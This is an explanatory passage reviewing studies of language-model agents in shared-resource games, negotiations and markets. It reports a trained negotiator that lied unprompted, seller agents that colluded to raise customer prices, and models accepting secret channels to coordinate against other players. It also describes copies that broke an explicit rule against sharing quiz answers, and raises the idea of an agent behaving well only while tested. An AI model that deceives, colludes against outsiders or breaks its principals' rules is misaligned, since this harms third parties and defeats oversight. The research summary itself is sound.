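*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) puts a greedy partner into a group of language models. Its simulation, GovSim, normally has five copies of one model share a resource for twelve months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then discuss the results. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If one takes 30 and the others take 10 each, only 30 tons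 remain and the lake recovers to 60. The group can then take only 30 tons, or 6 each, without shrinking the stock further.

In the newcomer experiment, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to agree on rules. A fifth agent then joined, which didn't know those rules and was instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 to 35 units.

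The survival rates correspond to 8 and 5 runs out of 15, with five runs in each of three versions of the game. A difference of three runs is weak evidence of how much damage one greedy agent does. The newcomer was both greedy and uninformed, and there was no well-meaning newcomer for comparison, so it isn't clear which trait mattered more. In one run, the original agents talked the newcomer into taking less.

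### How real the misaligned partners were

The researchers created each troublesome partner in these experiments by prompting or training a model. No agent is known to have acquired a bad goal by accident.

| Study | Partner | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Greedy newcomer | Prompt |
| Keppo and colleagues | Impatient seller | Prompt |
| Piche and colleagues | Lying negotiator | Training for its own points |
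| Weis and colleagues | Extorter | Training against one frozen network |
| Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues | Go attacker | Training against one frozen program |

A model prompted to pursue a conflicting goal keeps most of its ordinary habits. GPT-4o may have given in to the other fishers because it is generally agreeable, and a model that really wanted more fish might only have pretended to agree. The same doubt applies to the selfish instructions in Long and Teplica's experiments.

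A trained stand-in has learned its behaviour more thoroughly, and the lies about scissors and rock are notable because nobody asked for them. But it still pursues the score the experimenter chose. The finding that an opponent learns to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent therefore applies to opponents that pursue points. An agent with a goal outside the game might not respond to losing points. It might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which none of these stand-ins had any reason to do.

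### When copies cooperate against others

Welfare counts only the players' payoffs, so it leaves out customers, users and anyone else outside the game. Keppo and colleagues' two patient sellers cooperated very well by that measure, but their customers paid 22% more. This fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion, and their case studies of it include pricing algorithms in the German petrol market.

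Mixed partners can reduce collusion, so what looks like a failure of cooperation in one game may protect people in another. The same may be true in real markets. In research that Keppo and colleagues cite, pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when all the local competitors used them. In Keppo and colleagues' own experiment, three patient sellers charged 36% above the competitive level, but five charged only 3% above it.

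Mixing different models doesn't always break up collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion can form again after a new agent replaces one of the colluders, even if the new agent runs on a different model.

Models can also choose to collude when offered a way to do it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a private channel or secret advice that they could share with one other player in a four-player game. They told the models that this was unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when the offer didn't mention unfairness, both accepted in about half of cases or more. When four smaller models used the tools in play, the allies coordinated against the other players and did better than them.

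These were games, one of them built around bluffing, so some models may have treated the offer as a permitted move. Even so, whether an alliance formed depended heavily on the partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer but usually invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. Only 30% of the private-channel offers that GPT-4.1 accepted led to an alliance, and only 3% of the secret-advice offers did. GPT-4.1 almost always agreed when Gemini 2.5 Flash invited it, so a group of GPT-4.1 copies would probably have formed far more alliances.

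Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, studied collusion that nobody had offered or suggested. Copies of a model took the same quiz, each with only some of the answers, and could write on a shared wiki. The prompt forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's. On average across five models, copies that lacked an answer took it from another copy 17% of the time in groups of two and 56% in groups of 128. They could find each other without arranging it because copies tend to make the same choices. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the results for each model alone would predict.

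Nothing in the prompt told these copies to break the rule, so they had not been set up to act as badly behaved agents. Some models obeyed the rule. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while it was in the prompt, but they shared answers at 55% of opportunities without it. The same ability to coordinate can count as teamwork or collusion, depending on whether a rule forbids its use.

Self-play is therefore a demanding test for collusion, but often an easy one for cooperation. Testing only two copies may still understate collusion. Tan and colleagues could predict results for groups of up to 16 copies from the behaviour of pairs, typically to within two percentage points. In larger groups, most models colluded more than predicted, partly because copies posted more answers after seeing others do so.
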